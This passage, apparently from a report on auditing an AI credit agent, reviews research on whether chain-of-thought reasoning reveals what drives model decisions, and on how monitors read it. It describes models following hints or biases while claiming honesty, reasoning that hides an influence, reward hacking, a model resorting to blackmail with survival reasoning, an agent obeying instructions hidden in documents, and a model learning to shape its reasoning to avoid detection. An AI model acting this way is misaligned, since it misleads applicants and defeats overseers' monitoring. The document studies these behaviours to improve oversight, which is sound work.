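In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues ran the test closest to the credit agent's work. They had seven models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model proposed factors that might affect the decisions, then wrote two versions of each application, one with a given factor and one without. The researchers looked for factors that shifted the decisions but that the models cited in their reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

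One factor was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair, the reasoning for one version described a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the reasoning for the other described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Either text would have looked like an ordinary financial argument to a reader. Two Gemma models also favoured formally written applications without citing the writing style in their reasoning.

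These effects are small, and the models are no longer new. The edited applications may also differ in more than the intended factor, although a language model filtered out 42% of the candidates for that reason. The religion example still matters for A-17 because it shows that a factor can influence the reasoning without appearing in it. Similarly, the default might have led the model to call a margin of 70 euros "thin" when it would otherwise have called it "adequate".

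The credit agent reads about the default in a tool result, whereas most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, measured whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with text that revealed the user's leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

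They count a decision as recorded only if the chain of thought states an intention to tailor the answer to the user's view. A passing mention isn't enough. They then calculate how often a model follows the view without recording the decision:

$$\text{unrecorded adoption} = \text{following rate} \times (1 - \text{recording rate})$$

If a model followed the user's view in half of its answers and recorded doing so in 40% of those, it would have followed the view without recording it in 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6). For all 15 models, this unrecorded share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the view came from a tool result. All the models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the view from raw material.

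The lender's statement summariser may therefore help a little, because it states the default plainly. If the lender removed it and gave the agent the raw statements, the agent might mention the default less often in its reasoning, even when the default mattered. Telling the agent to name its sources doesn't reliably fix this. When Gema and colleagues tried this, the gap between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of those seven, the narrower gap was hardly an improvement, because unrecorded adoption rose for user messages.

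Their test covers only one step of an agent's work. The researchers wrote the tool call themselves, and each model then produced a single response. The test was about opinions rather than credit. Another language model judged the reasoning. A second judge gave different absolute rates but confirmed the main differences, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Betley and colleagues tested leading commercial models by having a user ask for the most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and add that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. In one run, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million. The summary of its reasoning contains successive estimates of 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, along with repeated statements that it was giving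 an honest estimate.

Betley and colleagues estimate that, across nine such questions, this kind of bias affected about 80% of runs by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 16% of runs by GPT-5.6. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that it was aiming for the good cause, whereas the Claude models often wrote that they had not been influenced. Betley and colleagues caution against ranking the models on these results because they developed the tasks mainly on Claude.

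The researchers also had access to some of Claude's raw reasoning, which almost never acknowledged the influence. The summaries acknowledged it more often, probably because the summariser sometimes dropped a claim of honesty or added a mention of an influence that the raw text didn't state. When an API customer measures faithfulness from summaries, the result therefore partly reflects the summariser's changes.

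In another of their tests, coding agents graded answers in a spreadsheet. One model had written all the answers, but the labels attributed them to different models. All the agents gave higher marks to answers attributed to more capable models, and their reports to the user mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the marks. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The spreadsheet test resembles the bank-statement summary because in both cases the agent finds the irrelevant detail while reading material for its task.

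### Editing and resampling the reasoning

Hint tests show what a text leaves out. Researchers test whether the text contributes to the action by changing the text and checking whether the action changes too. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The answer often stayed the same, which suggests that it hadn't depended on those steps, but the results varied considerably from task to task.

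Recent tests on agents find a stronger connection. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent moves files, and each task has two versions, one with a particular file locked and one with it unlocked. With its own reasoning, the agent never moved the locked file. When the experimenters replaced that reasoning with text from the unlocked version, the agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs with one small Qwen model and 41 of 104 with another. The agent often acted on the replacement reasoning even though its prompt still showed that the file was locked.

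*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar transplant. The experimenters gave an agent the prompt from one decision and most of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. In 68.9% of 396 such pairs, the agent's top-ranked action matched the transplanted reasoning. When the reasoning and the prompt pointed to the same action, the figure was 98.5%. Written reasoning therefore strongly influenced what the agent did, but in nearly a third of the mismatched pairs the agent ranked a different action highest.

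Written reasoning can determine the answer almost completely if software carries out the last step. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests models that write an intermediate structure and then answer from it. The experimenters edit that structure and measure how far the answer fails to follow the edit. On one dataset, this gap was as large as 0.63 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it fell to 0.03 or less when a tool computed the answer from the structure. This supports letting code apply the affordability rule.

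Text inserted by hand might be something the model would never have written, and the model may react to it as odd. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that such edits have small and unstable effects in decision tasks, and recommends resampling instead. The researcher cuts the reasoning just before a chosen sentence, lets the model continue many times, and compares the decisions that follow when the continuation makes the same point and when it doesn't. *Thought Anchors* (2025) adds that the researcher should set aside replacement sentences that repeat the original, because including them would partly compare the sentence with itself.

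With an open-weight model, the lender could test a refusal whose reasoning includes "there is also an old default" by generating, say, 100 continuations from the point just before that sentence. If the agent declined about equally often whether or not the default came up, the sentence probably had little effect. A mention of the default therefore doesn't prove that it mattered. *Thought Branches* reports that in tests where a model resorts to blackmail, the sentences about its own survival had little causal effect on that choice, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive.

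The same experiments also help explain how a hint can influence reasoning that never mentions it. Such hints shaped the reasoning gradually, and their effect persisted after the researchers removed them. A customer who reaches the model only through an API usually can't intervene in its hidden reasoning this way, but can rerun a whole model call from the logged prompt.

### A worked test with an underwriter's note

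The following test and its numbers are invented. The lender takes 300 past applications with a "marginal" affordability result, all of which the agent approved in a first run. It then runs each application twice more, once unchanged and once with the added note "Underwriter's first impression: not keen." The note is irrelevant because the lender's policy gives first impressions no weight. The lender can read the agent's reasoning in both runs.

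| Run | Approved | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| First run without the note, used to select the applications | 300 | 0 |
| Second run without the note | 285 | 15 |
| Run with the note | 240 | 60 |

Compared with the first run, the decision changes in 60 cases after the lender adds the note. The reasoning mentions the note in 24 of these, or 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. A common way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval, in which *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96:

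$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 29% to 53%. The lender can't tell from this test whether the reasoning mentions an influential note in under a third of cases or in just over half. To narrow the interval to 36–44%, the lender would need about 600 changed decisions, which would require about 3,000 applications.

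Some of the 60 decisions would have changed anyway, because an agent that approves a marginal application once may decline it the next time. The second run without the note measures this. The agent declined 5% of the applications in that run and 20% with the note. Betley and colleagues have a formula that estimates the share of runs in which the factor really decided the outcome:

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} \approx 0.158$$

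That is about 47 of the 300 runs, so roughly 13 of the 60 refusals happened by chance. The note didn't influence those 13, so the lender shouldn't count a failure to mention it there as a failure of disclosure. But nobody can tell which 13 they were. If all 24 mentions of the note were in the other 47 refusals, the disclosure rate is 51%. If all 13 chance refusals mentioned the note, only 11 mentions remain for the 47, and the rate is 23%. Betley and colleagues use the assumption most favourable to the model, which here gives 51%.

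Arcuschin and colleagues deal with chance by counting changes in both directions. If the note turned 60 approvals into refusals and a similar number of refusals into approvals, the agent might just be inconsistent. They use McNemar's test to check whether the difference between the two counts is too large to be due to chance. The lender's sample contains only approved applications, so the lender would have to add refused ones to use this method. The test shows that a factor has an effect overall, but chance still produced some of the flipped decisions, so their figure of 12.4% for religion averages over real and accidental flips.

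The lender also has to decide what counts as a mention. Suppose that in 10 of the 24 texts, the agent writes that it noticed the note and ignored it. Arcuschin and colleagues would count these as mentions, because the reasoning at least draws attention to the factor. But a reader who believed them would be misled, and a stricter count that excluded them would leave 14 of 60, or 23%. Automated judges can also introduce error. Young's three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. One person would need about 45 hours to read all 60 texts if each ran to 15,000 tokens, which seems reasonable for a test that the lender may rely on for a year.

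### Silence about a note and silence about income

A low rate for the planted note doesn't mean that the agent mentions income and debts as rarely. To compare a margin with an instalment, a model has to combine several figures, and writing them down helps. It can follow the note's "not keen" without calculating anything. The note also looks out of place, and a model that suspects manipulation may write that it is disregarding the note and then follow it anyway. Most of the models Betley and colleagues tested recognised the donation offer as an attempt to manipulate them.

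In other tests too, models disclosed some factors more often than others. In an experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. On the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 97% of the candidate factors for one model because it already cited them often enough in its reasoning. Written reasoning probably includes ordinary financial grounds most of the time.

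The settled default is more like the note than like income, because the agent's instructions tell it to disregard such defaults. If the agent refused an application because of one, an honest account would admit that it had broken its instructions. The lender should therefore test the default directly. Its earlier test of 500 pairs produced only four in which adding a default usually changed the decision, far too few to estimate how often the reasoning mentions the default. Testing marginal applications would produce more such pairs, because small influences are more likely to change those decisions.

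### Whether a chain of thought can be an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that a chain of thought isn't an explanation by itself. They still support using chains of thought to communicate with users and monitor models, and object only to treating the text as an account of the model's reasoning without further checks. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought, and it labeled 21.7% as relying on the text in this way for a central claim.

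Barez and colleagues also cite failures that don't involve hints. A model may calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the correction. Its answer must have come from something other than the written steps. They consider this less serious than written reasoning that rationalises a hinted answer, because a reader can spot the inconsistency without access to the model.

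Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of the paper. They argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful text with incomplete text, because any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then replaced each text that omitted the hint with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%, so the text had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

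They also generated many reasoning texts for each question and measured the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance rose to nearly 90% within 16 texts for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual marks, generating more texts made little difference.

This is a good reply to the claim that chains of thought have no effect on what a model does, and the transplant experiments on agents support it. It helps the lender less, because a record can fail just by being incomplete. If the reasoning on A-17 contributed to the refusal but left out the default, it would pass the three-dots test, and the applicant would still receive the wrong reason. The lender also has only one reasoning text from the original run, so it gains little from knowing that one of 16 others might have mentioned the default.

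Others object that the hint tests use questions that are too easy. A model that can answer at once doesn't need to write out the hint, whereas a task with a long series of dependent steps forces it to write some of them down, so the text is more likely to show what drove the answer. Gema and colleagues accept that using easy questions may limit their own results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise argues that a task's difficulty affects whether the reasoning plays a causal role.

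*Computation, Not Memory* gives this objection some support. In one version of its task, a file's status changes partway through, so the agent has to work out the current status. Without written reasoning, one model moved the now-locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. With its own written reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. The model evidently needed the text to keep track of the change.

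But a hard task doesn't guarantee a complete account of the reasoning. On hard competition mathematics, models sometimes make a nonsensical leap and still reach the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models recognize such steps as illogical. In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed one, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so this is weak evidence that the model recognized the leaps. Even so, the leaps are a problem for the view that hard tasks force a model to show its work.

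The objection about easy questions is also a poor defence of the credit agent's reasoning. The affordability tool has already done the arithmetic, so an old default could tip the decision without the model needing to write down any calculation. A-17 resembles the easy exam questions in this respect. The objection would be stronger for an agent that traces a software fault through twenty files, because it must keep track of what it has ruled out.

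The lender can treat the written reasoning as evidence about the factors it mentions, particularly where an edit or rerun confirms that they matter. If the reasoning doesn't mention a factor, the lender should conclude that the factor didn't matter only as far as its own tests support that.

### What an average rate says about one refusal

Suppose the decrypted reasoning on A-17 doesn't mention the default. The lender wants to know how likely it is that the default changed the decision anyway. The 40% rate is how often the reasoning mentions a factor *when that factor changed the decision*, not the chance that this text is faithful. To estimate that likelihood, the lender also needs to know how often defaults cause refusals.

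Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 marginal applications that each mention a settled default. The default caused 100 of these refusals, and the agent's reasoning cites it in 40% of those 100 and in 5% of the other 900.

| | Reasoning cites the default | Reasoning is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default caused the refusal | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Something else caused it | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

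Before reading the reasoning, the lender would put the chance that the default caused a given refusal at 10%. If the reasoning doesn't mention the default, the chance falls only to 60 in 915, or about 7%, so the omission is weak evidence. If the reasoning does cite the default, the chance rises to 40 in 85, or 47%, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't establish that the default caused the refusal. With a mention rate of 90%, only 10 of the 100 refusals caused by the default would have reasoning that omits it, and an omission would lower the chance to about 1%.

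These figures apply to A-17 only if it resembles the cases in the test. The 40% came from an underwriter's note, and the rate for a default in a tool result could be lower. The rate may also change with the next release of the model. Betley and colleagues say their method can't determine whether any particular run was biased, because they measure bias by comparing many runs, and the same is true of the lender's test.

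The lender can learn more about A-17 by rerunning that application than from any average. In the invented reruns described earlier, removing the sentence about the default cut the refusals from 16 to two, which suggests that at least 14 of the 16 depended on it. The lender could make this comparison without reading the agent's reasoning.

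## Testing whether written reasoning is useful, and whether it stays so

The lender has a good reason to rerun A-17 because the applicant complained. Rerunning every application twenty times with a suspect detail and twenty times without it would add 80,000 runs a day. The lender needs a way to choose which applications to examine closely that takes less computation, and reading the agent's reasoning might be good enough for that even if the reasoning is incomplete.

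Researchers call this monitorability, the degree to which a reader of the record can predict or detect a given property of the agent's behaviour. The reader, or monitor, is usually another model. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, explains why the company measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the product can still follow the calculation. A-17 is a harder case because a reader can't infer the influence of a default that the reasoning leaves out, unless something else in the text looks wrong.

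### Tasks that models can't do without writing

A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) consider the first reason much more dependable. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which produce each token by passing information through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as written text, so any long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally read this text, because models learn to use words much as people do, but they don't claim that all the relevant reasoning appears there.

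METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this idea. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a line that stated the answer to an email containing a brainteaser whose solution, plus four, was the answer. METR also measured whether each model could work out each clue without writing anything.

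Among 21,272 runs with clues that a model couldn't work out silently, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for solving it. The models still often failed the stricter standard of the earlier hint tests, which requires a model to admit using the clue. METR illustrates the difference with an invented example in which a model works through the clue's arithmetic but claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. METR's results support Zaman and Srivastava's distinction between incomplete and unfaithful text.

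METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to decide whether there had been one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well when the clues were so easy that the models didn't need to write about them, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a proper derivation.

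A refusal at a margin of 70 euros needs no such derivation, so the result may not carry over to loans. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and acknowledges that this may have led the models to mention the clues more often.

### How much the reasoning adds to the action log

*CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports an early result from the company's own training runs. OpenAI used GPT-4o, an older model, to check a more advanced model's reasoning during coding tasks for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. This worked much better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

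OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is a broader study, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some evaluations, the researchers make one change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether it influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something the researchers can check in the output, such as whether the code cheats. The lender's problem with settled defaults belongs with the hint tests.

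OpenAI scores a monitor with a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that read only actions and outputs, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a single figure for the gain. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitors did badly on one test, which measured whether they could detect from the reasoning that a model was trying to please the user. Of the behaviors tested, trying to please the user may be the most like a settled default, since a model can follow either influence without working anything out.

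Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, also helped. But the new reasoning it wrote before replying helped monitors more than the reply itself. The lender would get at best a summary of that reasoning, so its monitor might do worse than OpenAI's, which had the raw text.

### Two faulty runs among 2,000

Even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose that two of the day's 2,000 runs are faulty, perhaps because the agent counted a settled default against someone or obeyed an instruction hidden in a document. The monitor catches 80% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones:

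$$2 \times 0.80 = 1.6 \text{ real alarms}, \qquad 1{,}998 \times 0.02 \approx 40 \text{ false alarms}$$

That makes about 42 alarms a day. Although the monitor classifies 98% of all runs correctly, only about 1 in 26 alarms is real. It also misses two faulty runs every five days. If staff spent 45 minutes reading the full reasoning behind each alarm, the lender would need four full-time employees for this alone.

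| Monitor and what it reads | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 runs; catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 1.6 | 40 | 1 in 26 |
| All 2,000 runs, with METR's rates of 99.3% and 3.8% | 2.0 | 76 | 1 in 39 |
| Only the 100 runs that mention a settled default, one of them faulty; 80% and 2% | 0.8 | 2 | 1 in 3.5 |

The monitor with METR's rates has a better g-mean² (0.96, against 0.78) but a worse ratio of false alarms to real ones. Both can be true because g-mean² doesn't account for how rare faults are. The lender gains more by narrowing what the monitor reads. It can do this using the action log, which contains every bank-statement summary and so identifies the 100 runs where a default could have mattered.

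OpenAI deals with the same problem in stages, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In most settings, small classifiers first screen a model's internal activity, and OpenAI accepts many false alarms at this stage. A model then reviews the flagged activity, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent examines whatever still looks suspicious. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag.

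Having a second monitor read the same text would help the lender less than it seems, because reasoning that misled one monitor may well mislead another. The lender would do better to follow each alarm with an experiment. Forty reruns for each of 42 alarms come to 1,680 a day, which is feasible, while 80,000 is not. Random checks are still worth doing, but if the lender examined 5% of the unflagged runs, it would find a missed fault only about once in fifty days.

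### What makes reasoning less informative

These rates are specific to particular models, and a supplier can change them unintentionally. Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final result, the chain of thought can contain whatever helps the model reach it, but scoring the reasoning as well trains the model to write reasoning that scores well.

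Suppose a supplier marked down any reasoning that counts a settled default against an applicant. The model could improve its score by no longer counting such defaults, or by still counting them without writing about it, and the grader couldn't tell which it had done.

Pressure on the reasoning can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning. People who see the reasoning while rating answers may prefer answers with pleasant reasoning, and later models learn from those ratings.

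Companies that try to avoid grading the reasoning have done it by accident, and customers could not have discovered this from their own logs. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that it had happened in the training of some recent models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought of its Mythos model to the reward calculation and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

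OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend that automated graders have no access to the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The accidents are a reason to want evidence that a company has followed this recommendation.

Written reasoning can also become less useful even if nobody grades it. Rewards for short reasoning encourage a model to skip steps, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models rewarded only for results drifted from readable English. A larger model can do more in its activations before it writes each token, so it may need fewer words for the same task. OpenAI's 2025 study found that a smaller model with more time to reason could sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor. The study calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax", and a lender with a fairly simple task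 might accept it.

New architectures could let a model take many more steps between tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. The experts it interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra itself.

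### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives the details. For that report, OpenAI reran its 2025 tests and added some new ones.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions also generally did worse, while those that saw only actions and outputs did better. Astra tends to write less reasoning than Sol, and more often writes none or almost none. In several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length from both models.

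The gap didn't close in a test with health questions, where the prompt included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. The lender has the same fear about A-17. Astra's final answers in that test cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Earlier experiments with open-weight models had found the opposite pattern, in which the models acknowledged hints in their reasoning but left them out of their answers. The lender should therefore have its monitor read both the reasoning and the final answers.

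OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form of its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Readers can trust written reasoning less when a model can shape it more easily. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, but apparently only on tasks that need little written reasoning.

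The cause of the rise in controllability is uncertain. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning was involved, and quite confident that architecture changes don't explain the rise. The rise came with a greater ability to do tasks without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. If so, the argument from hard tasks is weakening, because fewer tasks are hard enough to require written reasoning.

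In the 2025 study, OpenAI examined two large training runs and found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning. With Astra, controllability rose during reinforcement learning. The two findings concern different measures, so they don't strictly conflict, but the earlier one is no longer very reassuring.

OpenAI stresses that the worrying results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. A model that misbehaves less may well be the better choice overall, even if its faults are harder to spot. This is only partly reassuring for record-keeping, because the lender still has to explain the refusals that go wrong. OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but it doesn't state the limit in the system card.

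No independent team appears to have repeated these tests on Astra. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, has since agreed to work inside OpenAI to assess whether reasoning behind attempts to subvert safeguards would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish its findings, though OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information.

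### Whether the law should demand satisfactory reasons

If a legislature required an agent's written reasoning to give satisfactory grounds for every refusal, a lender would get into trouble whenever the reasoning mentioned a settled default. The lender would then prefer a supplier whose model never mentioned one, and the supplier could achieve this by training the reasoning directly. The files would look better, but settled defaults might influence just as many decisions as before, and the monitor would have lost its best evidence of that influence.

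Korbak and colleagues raise a similar concern about showing the chain of thought to users. Showing it would let people report problems, but it could also create pressure to make the text "look safe" for legal and reputational reasons. They make no recommendation on whether to show it.

A duty to preserve whatever reasoning exists seems safer, because nobody has to approve of the text. An investigator can compare the reasoning with reruns, and a sentence that embarrasses the lender becomes useful evidence. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends something similar for its own agents, with transcripts kept in storage that nobody can rewrite.

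Preserving written reasoning would still give suppliers some incentive to prefer reasoning that reads well, because a court can order a company to produce stored text. The cheapest way to comply could also be to choose a model that writes very little. The law could counter this by requiring suppliers to measure monitorability and publish the results, which Korbak and colleagues advise suppliers to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, has urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard, according to Fortune.

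Such a standard could be too rigid. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that training the reasoning directly could make some models behave much better, and a rigid standard could prevent this even where the training would make the models only slightly harder to monitor. This is a good objection to freezing how future models reason, but it has little force against keeping the reasoning a model has already written.

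It is probably better to keep the two kinds of record separate. The law can require companies to give a good justification in the decision record, and to preserve the chain of thought without being judged on how it reads. Supervisors would have to avoid counting a clean chain of thought in the lender's favour.

### When to test again

The lender's figure of 80% would apply only to one agent, one supplier's summaries and one monitor. Suppliers' own results are a useful warning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Guan and colleagues promised to report such results with future models as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to OpenAI's safety strategy. But no supplier tests for settled defaults in loan applications.

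The lender therefore needs its own set of runs in which it knows that the default mattered. Guan and colleagues discovered how easily chance can spoil such a set. In one of OpenAI's tests, monitorability seemed to fall late in training, but the model had mostly stopped showing the behaviour in question and the test was scoring ordinary mistakes. They now run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without, use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the change has a real effect, and score the monitor only on the other 12. The lender could keep an application if the refusal rate with the default, *p₁*, exceeds the rate without it, *p₀*, by enough:

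$$p_1 - p_0 > 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{18} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{18}}$$

If the agent refused 12 of 18 times with the default and 4 of 18 without, the difference of 0.44 exceeds the threshold of 0.29, so the application qualifies. The lender has to repeat the selection for each new model. If hardly any applications qualify, that is good for applicants, but it leaves the monitor untested.

The lender would need about 290 faulty runs from each version, ideally from different applications, to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. About 80 faulty runs from each version would be enough to notice a fall to 60%. The lender should also include about 2,000 sound runs, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 2% to within roughly 0.6 percentage points.

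Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a quicker check in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). It is a prompt that any capable model can use to score reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The scores could alert the lender to reasoning that has become cryptic or too short. They wouldn't reveal the problem in A-17, because a reader can get from "the margin is too thin" to "decline" regardless of what led the model to that decision. Emmons and colleagues present the check as a complement to tests against deliberately evasive models.

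The schedule below is a suggestion for the credit agent. Some of the events in it may also be substantial modifications under the AI Act, in which case the lender can do both assessments together.

| When | What to run | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | Reasoning length and the share of missing summaries on the 300 fixed applications | Length falls by a quarter, or missing summaries double |
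| Before a new prompt or tool goes live | 80 faulty runs, plus the legibility and coverage scores | The catch rate is below 60% |
| Before a new model version goes live, or when the supplier changes its summariser | 290 faulty and 2,000 sound runs | The catch rate is below 70%, or false alarms exceed 3% |
| When the lender changes the monitor's own model or prompt | The new monitor on stored runs from the last full test | It does worse than the old monitor |
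| When a supplier reports lower monitorability or accidental grading | The full test, even if the version in use hasn't changed | The same limits as for a new model |
| Every six months without a known change | 80 faulty runs | The catch rate is below 60% |

If a supplier retires a model at short notice, the lender may not be able to finish the full test on the replacement in time. Until it has measured the catch rate for the replacement, the lender should send every refusal that mentions a settled default to an employee, whether or not the monitor raises an alarm.

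## Reconstructing a decision or an incident from the record

Sooner or later, an employee of the lender will have to pick one application out of thousands and find out what happened to it, because of an alert, a complaint or a letter from the supervisor. People who start by opening the log tend to answer an easier question than the one somebody asked. It is safer to work in this order:

1. Fix the question, and split it until each part has a definite answer.
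2. List the facts that would settle each part, before looking at the log.
3. Find the entry for each fact, and write down which facts have none.
4. Check the integrity of those entries and look for gaps around them.
5. Grade each answer as shown, supported or not answerable.

The second step requires a narrow question, such as "Did the agent read about the settled default?" or "Could an employee have stopped the refusal?" "Why did you refuse me?" is too broad. To answer the question about the employee, an investigator needs to know who had the authority to stop the refusal, when that person could first see it, and when the letter went out.

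In the fourth step, the investigator recalculates the hash chain and compares it with the auditor's copy. A match only rules out later changes, so the investigator also checks that every tool request has a result, that the trace has an end, and that the loan database and the letter agree with the log. If two systems supplied the entries, their clocks may differ by more than the time between the events in question.

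An answer is *shown* if the entries leave no reasonable alternative. It is *supported* if the evidence favours it but is compatible with another answer. A question is *not answerable* if the record would look the same whichever answer were true. A quick way to choose a grade is to imagine that the opposite answer is true and ask what would be different in the record. The action log of A-17 would be the same whether or not the default led to the refusal, so that question is not answerable from the log.

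### What a record needs in order to answer a question

Janssen proposes a criterion for deciding in advance which yes-or-no questions about specific events a record can answer. He counts a question as answerable if some procedure can derive the right answer from the record alone, in every case the question covers. He argues that this requires both typing and relations between events. Typing connects an event to the legally relevant category, for example by marking a text as personal data or an address as outside the company. Relations include that one text derives from another, or that a permission was still valid when an agent used it.

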